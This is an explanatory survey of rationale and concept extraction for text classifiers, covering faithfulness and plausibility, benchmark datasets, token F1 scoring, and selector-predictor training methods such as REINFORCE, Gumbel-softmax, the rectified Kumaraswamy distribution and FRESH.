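# Rationale and concept extraction for explaining text classifiers

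## Rationales, concepts and the terms used to judge them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "supported" or "refuted" for a factual claim. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that output a label and a probability but no reason for the prediction. Rationale extraction and concept extraction are two ways of supplying that reason. A rationale is a subset of the input text offered as the basis of one prediction. A concept is a human-readable property of a text, such as "praises the service", and a concept explanation lists the properties found in the text and how each contributed to the label. These explanations matter most when someone has to check a decision before acting on it, as in medicine or fact-checking.

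A neural classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Further layers combine the embeddings into a single vector for the whole text, and a final step turns that vector into a probability for each label. During training, a loss function measures how far these probabilities are from the correct labels. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss, but nothing in this procedure makes the numbers computed between input and output readable to a person.

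### One review, three explanations

Take an invented hotel review of 40 words, and a classifier that has to decide whether the guest liked the service:

> We stayed two nights in March. The room was small but spotless, and the street outside was noisy until late. The staff were kind and fixed our booking in minutes. Breakfast was cold, and the coffee came from a machine.

The classifier predicts "positive". A rationale for that prediction would be the third sentence, "The staff were kind and fixed our booking in minutes". In the computer it takes the form of a mask, a list of 40 zeros and ones with ones in positions 21 to 30. The rationale length, meaning the share of the input selected, is 10 out of 40, or 25%. (Many papers call this "sparsity".)

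A concept explanation of the same prediction might list "praises the staff: yes", "problem solved quickly: yes" and "complains of rudeness: no". The phrase "praises the staff" comes from a fixed vocabulary applied to every review and does not appear in this one. The shared vocabulary makes predictions easy to compare, but the reader has to trust that the score behind each phrase measures what the phrase describes.

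A word-importance map gives every word a number, such as 0.41 for "kind", 0.22 for "fixed", 0.09 for "spotless", −0.06 for "cold" and near zero for most of the rest. These maps usually appear as coloured text. Unlike a rationale, a map includes every word, and the low-scoring words may still have contributed to the prediction.

Explanations can also be new text. The survey *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (2023) separates extractive rationales, which are pieces of the input, from abstractive ones, which a model writes in its own words. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before they answer. Free text can refer to things outside the input, so researchers can't test it by deleting it from the input and seeing whether the prediction changes.

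### Self-explaining models and post-hoc explanation

A self-explaining model computes its prediction from the explanation. In the hotel example, a selector would pick out the ten words, and a predictor would assign the label from those words alone. (Papers often call the selector a "generator" or "extractor", and the first paper on the design called the predictor an "encoder".) A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a classifier trained without explanation in mind. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, draw the same distinction between "joint" and "post-hoc" methods. Typical post-hoc procedures delete a word and record how the probability changes, compute the gradient of the output with respect to each embedding, or, in the method called LIME, fit a simple model to the classifier's predictions on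 many altered copies of the text.

Self-explaining models are appealing because the 30 words outside the mask never reach the predictor, so they cannot have contributed to its output directly. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call this "certification of exclusion". It does not extend to the selector, which has processed all 40 words and whose choice among them can depend on any of them. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes several ways select-then-predict models go wrong and reports experiments confirming that these failures occur in practice.

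Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention, the set of weights with which a network averages over its tokens. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on this interpretation. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, suggest the likely cause is that each token's vector already contains information from its neighbours by the time the network applies the weights. So a large weight at the position of "spotless" need not mean that the word itself mattered.

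### Faithful, plausible, useful

Jacovi and Goldberg are also the standard reference for the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which most later evaluation uses. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the prediction, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what people consider the right evidence. Suppose the hotel classifier relied on "spotless" because guests who praise the cleaning tend to praise the service too. The sentence about the staff would then be a plausible but unfaithful rationale. The word "spotless" would be faithful but rather implausible, and a developer would learn more from it because it exposes a fault in the classifier.

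They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made that prediction. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should never rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could see how the model worked would not need the explanation. The test should not use correct labels either, because a mistaken prediction needs a faithful explanation just as much as a correct one.

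Usefulness is a third property, separate from faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's computation. Sun likewise treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility as separate dimensions that each need their own evaluation.

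Each of these is a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the full computation loses something, so a critic can always find an input on which it misleads. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for graded measures. The two most common measures are sufficiency, which is how well the rationale alone yields the same prediction as the full text, and comprehensiveness, which is how much the prediction weakens when the rationale is removed.

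### Explaining the label or explaining the model

"Why is this review positive about the service?" can be a question about the review or about a particular classifier. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the answers can differ. It uses Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features by averaging each feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could become known. The method needs a rule for handling features that are not yet known, and that rule can either ignore or preserve their correlations with the known features.

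Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The first rule gave body mass index no importance, which is correct as a description of the model, while the second gave it some because it correlates with features the model did use. Neither rule is better for every purpose. The first worked much better for applicants who want to know why a bank's model turned them down, because changing the features it ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. The second found more of the right genes in a simulated search for the 40, out of 1,000, that determined the response to a drug.

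Papers on rationales often aim to explain the label rather than a particular classifier, though not all of them say so. Liu and colleagues state that their framework aims to explain the connection between a text and its label, independently of any specific model. For the hotel review, an explanation of the label should point to the words about the staff, since the label is about service. An explanation of the classifier has to include "spotless" if the classifier used that word. Evidence marked by people is a reasonable yardstick for explanations of the label, but it measures only the plausibility of explanations of the classifier.

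Someone auditing a classifier already in use therefore cannot train a new selector and predictor on the same labels and present the resulting rationales as the old classifier's reasons. Limited access to the model also restricts what an explanation can show. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), a method for tabular data, estimates importance from the data and the predictions alone. Because it cannot query the model, its estimates can at most be true to the data.

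### Where the methods came from

Rationales were first used to help train classifiers. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had an annotator highlight the passages that supported each label in 1,800 film reviews, about eight or nine per review. They made copies of each review with one highlighted passage deleted, and trained a linear classifier to classify the copies less confidently than the original. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting took most annotators about twice as long as labelling alone. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, applied the idea to neural networks with a model that estimates how likely each sentence is to be a rationale and weights it accordingly.

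In the same year, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a selector and a predictor together from the labels alone, without human highlights. They required a rationale to be short, coherent and sufficient for the prediction. Most later work on rationales extends or repairs this design.

Concept-based methods came a little later. *EDUCE* (2019) picks one excerpt of the text for each concept, decides whether the concept is present in it, and predicts the label from these yes-or-no decisions. No one names the concepts in advance. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) instead uses concepts that people have specified. The model first predicts these concepts, then predicts the label from them alone, so a user can correct a mistaken concept and see the prediction change. Much of the work on such bottlenecks concerns images, including *Latent Class Concept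 Bottleneck Models* (2026), which restates a problem that also affects text. This problem, called concept leakage, is that the concept scores can carry information about the label beyond what the concepts' names describe.

### The recurring datasets

A few collections of text come up again and again. BeerAdvocate is a website whose users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste, and the beer overall, on a scale of up to five stars, and write a review to go with the ratings. Lei and colleagues used about 1.5 million of these reviews, with an average length of 145 words. For 994 of them, annotators had marked which aspect each sentence discusses. The ratings are strongly correlated, at 63.5% on average between two aspects, and a model trained on all the reviews can learn to predict the rating for smell from remarks about taste. Lei and colleagues therefore selected 80,000 to 90,000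 less correlated reviews for each aspect. The hotel reviews have a similar structure, with separate labels for location, service and cleanliness. Liu and colleagues give these figures for the two-class versions now in use:

| Aspect | Training reviews | Annotated reviews (positive / negative) | Share of words marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 33,782 | 923 / 13 | 18.5% |
| Beer, aroma | 30,338 | 848 / 29 | 15.6% |
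| Beer, palate | 27,304 | 785 / 20 | 12.4% |
| Hotel, location | 14,472 | 104 / 96 | 8.5% |
| Hotel, service | 101,484 | 101 / 99 | 11.5% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 150,098 | 99 / 101 | 8.9% |

The annotated beer reviews are almost all positive, so a high score on them shows that a model can find praise but is almost no evidence that it can find complaints.

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank consists of single sentences from film reviews with sentiment labels, and its two-class version is called SST-2. Because its texts are so short, choosing a rationale is a different task from finding one sentence in a long review.

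DeYoung and colleagues assembled ERASER from seven existing datasets so researchers could compare methods on the same data. All seven include rationales marked by people. The last column gives the agreement between human annotators as token F1, which measures the overlap between two sets of words from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Average tokens | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
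| Evidence Inference | effect of a treatment in a trial report | 7,958 | 4,761 | not measured |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions on Wikipedia text | 6,363 | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | sentiment | 1,600 | 774 | 0.80 |
| FEVER | checking a claim against a source | 97,957 | 327 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC | questions that need several sentences | 24,029 | 303 | 0.75 |
| CoS-E | common-sense multiple choice | 8,733 | 28 | 0.65 |
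| e-SNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 911,938 | 16 | 0.80 |

### Scoring a rationale against human marks

The hotel review can illustrate how token F1 works. People marked the ten words of the sentence about the staff. A model selected eight words: "but spotless", "staff were kind" and "fixed our booking". Six of these eight are among the ten that people marked.

In this example, the model selects 8 words, people marked 10, and 6 words are in both sets. Precision is the share of the selected words that people also marked, 6/8 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the marked words that the model also selected, 6/10 = 0.60. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67. Many papers multiply by 100 and report 66.7.

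The score depends heavily on rationale length. If people marked 18.5% of the words and a model may select only 10%, even a selection with no wrong words has a recall of only 0.54 and an F1 of 0.70. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on beer appearance, the 2016 design scored 48.8 when it selected about 10% of the text, 72.1 at 20% and 65.7 at 30%. Comparing two methods is therefore of little use unless both select about the same share of the text.

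A model's score also depends on who marked the rationales. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators not to go out of their way to mark everything, and the annotators' averages ranged from 5 to 11 passages per review. The most thorough annotator marked at least part of 80% of the passages chosen by the least thorough, while the reverse figure was only 40%. A model loses precision when it selects real evidence that the annotator skipped.

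Older papers often use a more lenient measure. Lei and colleagues report a precision of 96.3% for beer appearance, but they counted a selected word as correct if it fell anywhere in a sentence about appearance, and they did not report recall. DeYoung and colleagues also use a stricter measure that scores whole passages. Two passages match only if the words they share make up more than half of all the words they cover together. Each of the model's two fragments from the staff sentence covers three of its ten words, an overlap of 0.3, so the selection with a token F1 of 0.67 scores zero on this measure.

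## Training a selector and a predictor together

In the 2016 model of Lei and colleagues, the selector gives each word a probability of entering the rationale, and the model randomly samples a mask from these probabilities. Because the model learns from labels alone, the selector can improve only through the predictor's results and a penalty on long or scattered selections.

### From a text to a mask

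Write x for the text, n for its number of words and z for the mask, with zₜ = 1 if the mask includes word t. In the simpler version of the model, independent selection, the probability of a whole mask is the product of the probabilities for its words:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x) × … × p(zₙ | x)

These probabilities come from a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. This one reads the text both forward and backward and combines the two summaries at each position. The probability for "kind" in the hotel review therefore depends on all 40 words, but not on whether the draw has picked "were", so a draw can easily break up a phrase. If "staff", "were" and "kind" each have a probability of 0.5, only one draw in eight contains all three.

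Dependent selection replaces each factor with p(zₜ | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁), so earlier choices can raise or lower the probability of selecting the next word. Lei and colleagues added a small recurrent layer of 30 units to track these choices. The selector must then sample the choices one at a time, from left to right.

Beer ratings are numbers, so the prediction loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A prediction of 0.8 for a beer rated 0.9 gives a loss of 0.01. Models that predict classes generally use cross-entropy instead.

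### The penalty on length and breaks

With the prediction loss alone, the selector could pass on the entire text, and the pair would work as an ordinary classifier. Lei and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

Ω(z) = λ₁ |z| + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here |z| is the number of selected words, and the sum counts breaks, where the mask switches between 0 and 1. The developer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. For the beer rationales, Lei and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set λ₂ to twice λ₁.

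With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, the penalty for selecting two adjacent words inside a text is 2 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0018. Two separated words have four breaks, so their penalty is 2 × 0.0003 + 4 × 0.0006 = 0.0030. In the hotel review, the penalty for the ten-word sentence about the staff is 0.0042. The eight words in three fragments that illustrated token F1 have a higher penalty, 0.0060, because they have six breaks rather than two.

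These amounts matter because the mean squared error of the best network on the full text was only 0.0087. Selecting an isolated word adds a penalty of 0.0015, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than that.

The penalty is a fixed amount per selected word, which doesn't directly set the rationale's length. Developers have to retrain with different amounts until the rationales are as long as they want. Later models usually set a target length instead. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) penalises the absolute difference between the share of the text selected and a preset share. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) penalises the squared difference between the number of selected tokens and a target number.

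The penalty on breaks is also still in use. *Less Is Moral* (2026) describes a classifier of moral themes whose selector learns from human-marked rationales. Even so, its training penalises the squared difference between the probabilities of neighbouring tokens. Because the difference is squared, gradual changes are penalised less than abrupt ones. A fall from 1 to 0 in one step adds 1 to the sum, while the same fall in two equal steps adds 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

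### Why a yes-or-no choice blocks the gradient

Ordinary training uses the gradient, which measures how the loss changes when a parameter changes very slightly. Suppose the selector gives "spotless" a probability of 0.62, and a fixed rule selects every word above 0.5. Raising the probability to 0.63 leaves the mask, the predictor's input and the loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero. At the threshold, the loss jumps and the gradient is undefined. This problem arises whenever a network has to make a discrete choice before producing its output. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (Wu, 2022) surveys ways around it.

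A mask drawn at random still consists of zeros and ones, so the obstacle remains. The average loss over all possible draws changes smoothly with the probabilities, but computing it exactly would take one run of the predictor for every possible mask. A text of 40 words has 2⁴⁰ possible masks, about 1.1 trillion.

Lei and colleagues estimate the gradient of this average from a few draws. Let C(z) be the total cost of a mask, prediction loss plus penalty, and let ∇ stand for the derivative with respect to the selector's parameters. For a given mask, C(z) does not depend on those parameters, so only the probabilities need differentiating:

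∇E[C] = Σ C(z) ∇p(z | x), summed over all masks z

The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log p = ∇p / p, and therefore ∇p = p ∇log p. Substituting this yields

∇E[C] = Σ p(z | x) C(z) ∇log p(z | x) = E[C(z) ∇log p(z | x)]

The right-hand side is an average over masks drawn from the selector, so training can estimate it by drawing a few masks, running the predictor on each, multiplying each loss by ∇log p for that mask, and averaging the results. This method is called REINFORCE, or the score-function estimator. The predictor doesn't need it, because once the mask is fixed, ordinary backpropagation gives the predictor's gradient.

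The gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, but single draws can be far off. Suppose a word has a selection probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.2 when the mask includes it and 0.5 when it does not. Including the word lowers the loss, so training should raise its score, the number that a logistic function turns into the probability. The derivative of log p with respect to the score is 0.5 if the draw includes the word and −0.5 if it does not, so the two possible estimates are 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. Their average, −0.075, is the true gradient. Training moves against the gradient, so the score rises on average, but it falls on every draw that includes the word.

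Subtracting a constant from the cost reduces the noise without changing the average, since ∇log p averages to zero. If the constant is 0.35, the mean cost in this example, both draws give −0.075. The noise is harder to remove in longer texts. In a 145-word review, one cost scales the update for all 145 choices, including those that had no effect on it. Lei and colleagues mention variance reduction as a possible extension of their method.

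### What the 2016 model selected

Lei and colleagues trained the model on beer reviews whose aspect ratings were less correlated. To find these reviews, they fitted a linear regression for each aspect that predicted its rating from the other four. They then kept selecting the reviews with the largest prediction errors, such as one that rates a beer's appearance high and its taste low, until the correlation within the selected set began to rise sharply. They left out taste because its correlation with the overall rating stayed above 50% even after this selection.

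The table gives precision in percent, with the percentage of words selected in brackets. The attention model selects the words with the highest attention weights. The support vector machine, an older linear classifier, selects the single words and word pairs with the largest weights.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3 (13) | 21.6 (7) | 24.9 (7) |
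| Attention | 80.6 (13) | 88.4 (7) | 65.3 (7) |
| Independent selection | 94.8 (13) | 93.8 (7) | 79.3 (7) |
| Dependent selection | 96.3 (14) | 95.1 (7) | 80.2 (7) |

The lenient sentence-level rule counted even "the" as correct if it came from a sentence about appearance. The figures therefore show that the selector found the right part of the review, but not that it picked the informative words there. The comparison with attention is still useful because the same rule applied to every method, and all of them selected nearly the same amount of text.

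Dependent selection raised precision by only about one point over independent selection. It learned faster, but both versions produced poor rationales in the early rounds of training and finished with similar results. Independent selection seems like the better choice for a developer who can train for a few more rounds.

Lei and colleagues also tested the model on finding similar questions in AskUbuntu, a forum about the Ubuntu operating system. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when similar questions appear nearer the top of the list. The score was 53.0 with the full body of each question and 60.0 with the title alone. Dependent selection scored 54.6 with 11.6% of the words and 55.6 with 32.8%. The selector could also take words from the title, which may explain part of its gain over the full body.

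### Gumbel-softmax: a blurred choice

Most later models avoid REINFORCE by turning the draw into a smooth calculation. Dai and Goebel describe the Gumbel-softmax as a standard component of rationale models by now. For each word, the selector outputs a score a₁ for selecting it and a score a₀ for leaving it out. The computer adds a random number to each score, g₁ and g₀, which it obtains as −ln(−ln u) from a number u drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Selecting the word whenever a₁ + g₁ exceeds a₀ + g₀ would reproduce the intended probabilities exactly, but it would again be a yes-or-no choice. The relaxation replaces the comparison with a soft mask value:

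s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁ + g₁ − a₀ − g₀) / τ))

The temperature τ controls how sharp the choice is. If the score for "select" is 0.5 higher than the other score after the random numbers are added, s is 0.52 at τ = 5, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1. The random numbers do not depend on the network's parameters, so for any given draw, s changes smoothly with the scores and has ordinary gradients.

A high temperature makes the selection inexact. With s = 0.52, the predictor receives "spotless" at about half strength and can still use it, so the word is neither fully in the rationale nor fully out of it. A low temperature brings back the variance. The derivative of s with respect to the lead is at most 0.25/τ, which is 0.05 at τ = 5 and 2.5 at τ = 0.1. At the low temperature, most draws contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and a few near-ties contribute a great deal. Developers therefore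 usually start with a high temperature and lower it gradually, from 5 to 0.1 in Dai and Goebel's experiments.

Dai and Goebel also use the straight-through estimator. The predictor receives a mask of zeros and ones, but the gradient is computed as if the mask had not been rounded. This prevents words from being partly selected during training, but the gradient no longer matches the function that the network computes. The gradient estimate is therefore biased, and averaging over more draws would not correct it. Wu reports that the estimator nevertheless works well in practice, and that researchers were still trying to explain why.

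Dai and Goebel trained such models on IMDB film reviews cut to 256 tokens, using versions of BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, as selector and predictor. The full-size version classified 91.2% of the reviews correctly from 9.7% of the tokens, compared with 91.4% from the full text. The smallest version's accuracy fell more, from 87.7% on the full text to 86.3% on the selected tokens. Dai and Goebel attribute the larger drop to a circular dependence, in which the selector needs a competent predictor to learn from and the predictor needs good selections. When the smallest version also learned from the masks and predictions of a full-size model, it reached 89.2%, which was higher than its accuracy on the full text.

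They did not compare the rationales with human annotations. Their results show that a tenth of the tokens is enough for accurate predictions, but not that a reader would find those tokens convincing.

### The rectified Kumaraswamy distribution

A Gumbel-softmax value comes close to 0 or 1 without ever reaching it. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, use a distribution that produces exact zeros and ones as well as values in between. The selector gives each word two positive numbers, a and b, which set the shape of a Kumaraswamy distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. The draw then takes three steps:

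1. Draw u evenly between 0 and 1 and compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a).
2. Stretch the range to run from slightly below 0 to slightly above 1, for instance with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
3. Replace every negative t with 0 and every t above 1 with 1.

With a = b = 0.5, the draw u = 0.1 gives k = 0.04 and t = −0.06, so the mask value is exactly 0. The draw u = 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.575, and u = 0.9 gives exactly 1. Over many draws, about 16% of the mask values are 0, 21% are 1 and 64% lie in between. Training can shift these proportions by changing a and b.

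The probability of an exact zero has a simple formula, so the expected numbers of selected words and breaks do too. Training can then penalise these expectations directly, without sampling noise. Bastings and colleagues also adjust the penalty weights λ₁ and λ₂ automatically during training until the expected share of selected text meets a target. When they tried the same adjustment with the 2016 model, training became unstable and sometimes ended with every word selected.

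The gradient is unbiased only for an altered problem in which words can pass at partial strength. Words can also pass at partial strength in the finished model. When a value between 0 and 1 is the most likely outcome for a word, the model multiplies the word's embedding by the mean of the underlying distribution. Plain highlighting of such a rationale hides the difference between words passed at partial and full strength. Draws of exactly 0 or 1 also get no gradient from the prediction loss, because a small change in t, the value before clipping, doesn't change the clipped value.

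On the beer reviews, the new model's precision was 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate when it selected 13%, 7% and 7% of the words. Bastings and colleagues' version of the 2016 model scored 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% when it selected the same proportions. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with five classes, the new model classified 45.8% of the test sentences correctly using about 40% of the words. The REINFORCE model got 42.2% right, and a classifier given the full sentences got 47.4% right. The words the new model dropped were mostly neutral in sentiment.

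The selector and predictor were small recurrent networks, and using larger networks did not always improve performance. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) kept a recurrent network for this design because it performed as well as BERT variants or better, even after tuning.

Both replacements still rely on random draws. *SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021) describes models trained with either REINFORCE or the smoother gradients as brittle, with results that vary considerably from run to run. It proposes a method without random draws. The selector scores every word and adds a bonus when two neighbouring words are both selected, while a budget limits how many words can be selected. An optimisation step inside the network then finds the mask with the best total score within that budget. The same text always gives the same mask and the gradient is exact, but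 the mask values may again be fractions.

### Evidence for and against a label

When a review contains both praise and complaints, a single mask mixes them together. Chang and colleagues instead extract a separate rationale for each class, including classes the text does not belong to. For the class "positive", one selector works on positive reviews and another on negative reviews. A third network, the discriminator, receives a selection and estimates the probability that it came from a positive review. Training rewards the discriminator for accurate estimates and both selectors for selections that receive high estimates. The class "negative" has a corresponding set of networks.

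Suppose, for example, that "kind" occurs in 30% of positive and 5% of negative reviews, and a comma in 95% of both. If the selector for positive reviews picks commas, the selector for negative reviews can pick them just as often, and the discriminator cannot tell the selections apart. If it picks "kind" wherever the word occurs, the other selector can pick "kind" in only 5% of its reviews. The selector for positive reviews therefore does best by picking words that are much more common in positive reviews. Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which words occur independently of each other and their order does not matter. They also use this result to argue that the method avoids degeneration, in which the selector learns to pick uninformative text during joint training.

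With about 10 to 12% of the words selected, token F1 on the beer reviews was 59.9 for appearance and 50.9 for palate, against 56.2 and 47.5 for the 2016 design. On aroma, the 2016 design scored higher, 57.3 against 40.1. Chang and colleagues suggest that the marked passages on aroma often mix praise and criticism, so a selector that looks only for praise misses part of them.

Evidence against the label is harder to select correctly. In one beer review with a positive label for appearance, the model selected "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" as evidence for the label and "really light body like water", which describes how the beer feels in the mouth, as evidence against it. In a test with human readers, the selections against the label for hotel cleanliness led them to guess the opposite sentiment 69% of the time, but the selected text was often about other aspects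 of the hotel. This is partly because the length target pushes the selector to choose a set amount of text even when the review contains little evidence for the class. Developers who show users evidence against a label should therefore expect some of it to be irrelevant.

### One transformer for both jobs

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) uses a single transformer with no separate selector. In one pass, the model outputs a probability and a soft mask for each class.

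The model learns to classify from the full text with a cross-entropy loss. To train the masks, the method uses the mask for the correct class to make two altered copies of the text, blending each token's embedding with that of a padding token. If "kind" has a mask value of 0.9, the rationale copy keeps 90% of its embedding and the remainder copy keeps 10%. The same model then classifies both copies. The loss is low if the model predicts the correct class from the rationale copy and gives that class a low probability on the remainder copy. Every step is differentiable, so training needs neither random sampling nor approximate gradients. The loss on the copies improves the masks but doesn't train the model to classify altered text.

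Brinner and Zarrieß also replaced the penalty on breaks. They found that raising the penalty soon led to masks with all words selected or none, neither of which contains a break. In their model, each token has a weight and a spread and adds to the mask scores of its neighbours as well as its own, so high mask values tend to occur on consecutive tokens. At a spread of 3, the value that training favours, a token's contribution falls to 72% of its full value at the next token, 26% two tokens away and 5% three tokens away.

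Unlike the 2016 model, this design predicts from the full text, so it can't guarantee that words outside the mask have no direct influence on the prediction. In this respect the masks resemble post-hoc explanations that the classifier has learned to produce, and their faithfulness has to be tested.

Brinner and Zarrieß ran such tests on film reviews and on 954 titles and abstracts from invasion biology, which the model assigned to ten hypotheses. For token F1, each method selected as many tokens as people had marked. To score the 2016 design, they built their own version with BERT-type networks.

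| Model | Abstracts: classification F1 | Abstracts: token F1 | Films: classification F1 | Films: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 0.776 | – | 0.965 | – |
| 2016 design | 0.753 | 0.270 | 0.930 | 0.508 |
| Brinner and Zarrieß | 0.777 | 0.416 | 0.975 | 0.544 |
| Trained on human rationales | 0.730 | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.626 |

The gap in token F1 is much wider on the abstracts. An abstract can address several hypotheses, and the 2016 design has only one mask for all of them. Removing the top-ranked tokens lowered the probability of the correct label by an average of 0.697 on the abstracts and 0.851 on the film reviews, compared with 0.367 and 0.210 for the 2016 design. These averages cover removals of 5 to 95% of the text. The 2016 design did better on sufficiency for the abstracts. Keeping only the top-ranked tokens lowered the probability by 0.088, but raised it by 0.052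 in the 2016 design, whose predictor had trained on such fragments.

The small lead over the standard classifier means little, and Brinner and Zarrieß attribute it to variation between training runs. In the conference version, Brinner and Zarrieß (2024) reported a classification F1 of 0.710 on the abstracts, below the standard classifier's 0.748. They chose among stages of training by rationale quality alone for that version, but also considered classification for the later one. They used human-marked validation texts for this choice in both versions, so a developer without such texts could not repeat the procedure exactly.

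Once trained, the model produces the label and the masks in one pass, while some of the post-hoc methods in the comparison need hundreds of passes per text. Training is slower than for a plain classifier because the altered copies require extra passes and the masks take longer to learn than the labels.

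## Extracting a rationale without joint training

In joint training, the selector learns from a predictor that is still learning, and the results can differ greatly from one run to the next. Developers can avoid this by training the models one after the other. They can also work out which words a trained classifier depends on without changing it. If the classifier is a large language model, they can prompt it to mark the decisive passages.

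### FRESH: one model after another

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, proposed a method called FRESH, which has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts.
2. Score every word by its importance to that classifier, using attention weights, gradients or any other scoring method.
3. Turn the scores into a mask by keeping either the k highest-scoring words or the run of k consecutive words with the highest total score.
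4. Train a new classifier, the predictor, on the selected words alone.

With k = 10, the hotel review might yield scattered words such as "kind", "fixed" and "spotless", or the whole sentence about the staff. Each model trains in the ordinary way, so none of the steps needs random masks or penalty weights. Developers can also train a separate selector to reproduce the masks from step 3. This did not improve results by itself, but it let Jain and colleagues add human-marked rationales to the training data, which helped slightly on Evidence Inference but not on MultiRC.

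They tested FRESH with BERT-type models on five datasets, including AG News, a collection of short news items on four topics. For Evidence Inference, they used only the abstracts of the trial reports. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores across classes. Each figure is for the mask shape, scattered or contiguous, that scored higher.

| Dataset (rationale length) | Full text | 2016 design | Bastings and colleagues' design | FRESH, attention | FRESH, gradients |
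|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (20%) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| AG News (20%) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Evidence Inference (10%) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Movie Reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC (20%) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

FRESH and the 2016 design differ more in stability than in average score. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the 2016 design selecting scattered words scored from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on the random seed, while FRESH with attention stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. The 2016 design also needed a search over 20 settings of its penalty weights, and a new search whenever the rationale length changed.

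Jain and colleagues fine-tuned only the top two layers of each transformer, which they note may hurt models that set the embeddings of unselected words to zero. Both jointly trained designs also tended to select either all the words or none, so the researchers cut the rationales to the required length at test time. The table is therefore good evidence about training with limited resources, but weaker evidence about what more careful joint training can achieve.

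To test whether people could use the rationales, Jain and colleagues showed crowd workers extracts from 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC passages and asked them to guess the label. On film reviews, the workers' majority guess was right 92% of the time with contiguous rationales from FRESH, 88% with the 2016 design and 99% with passages marked by people. But it was also right 84% of the time with randomly placed runs of words of the same length. On MultiRC, the figures were 69% for FRESH, 57% for the 2016 design, 87% for human-marked passages and 65% for random ones. With only 100 texts, FRESH's four-point lead over random selection there could easily be chance. The workers found unbroken passages easier to read than broken ones, by a wide margin on MultiRC (3.68 against 2.50 out of 5) and a narrow one on film reviews (3.88 against 3.63).

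### What FRESH guarantees

As in other self-explaining models, the predictor receives only the words in the rationale. This holds even if the attention weights or gradients in step 2 explain the first classifier poorly, because the scores only decide which words to pass on. A bad scoring method does, however, lower the predictor's accuracy.

As with any selector, the guarantee does not cover why a rationale was selected, because the first classifier processed the full text. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot readily show why it selected a particular rationale or how the predictor uses it.

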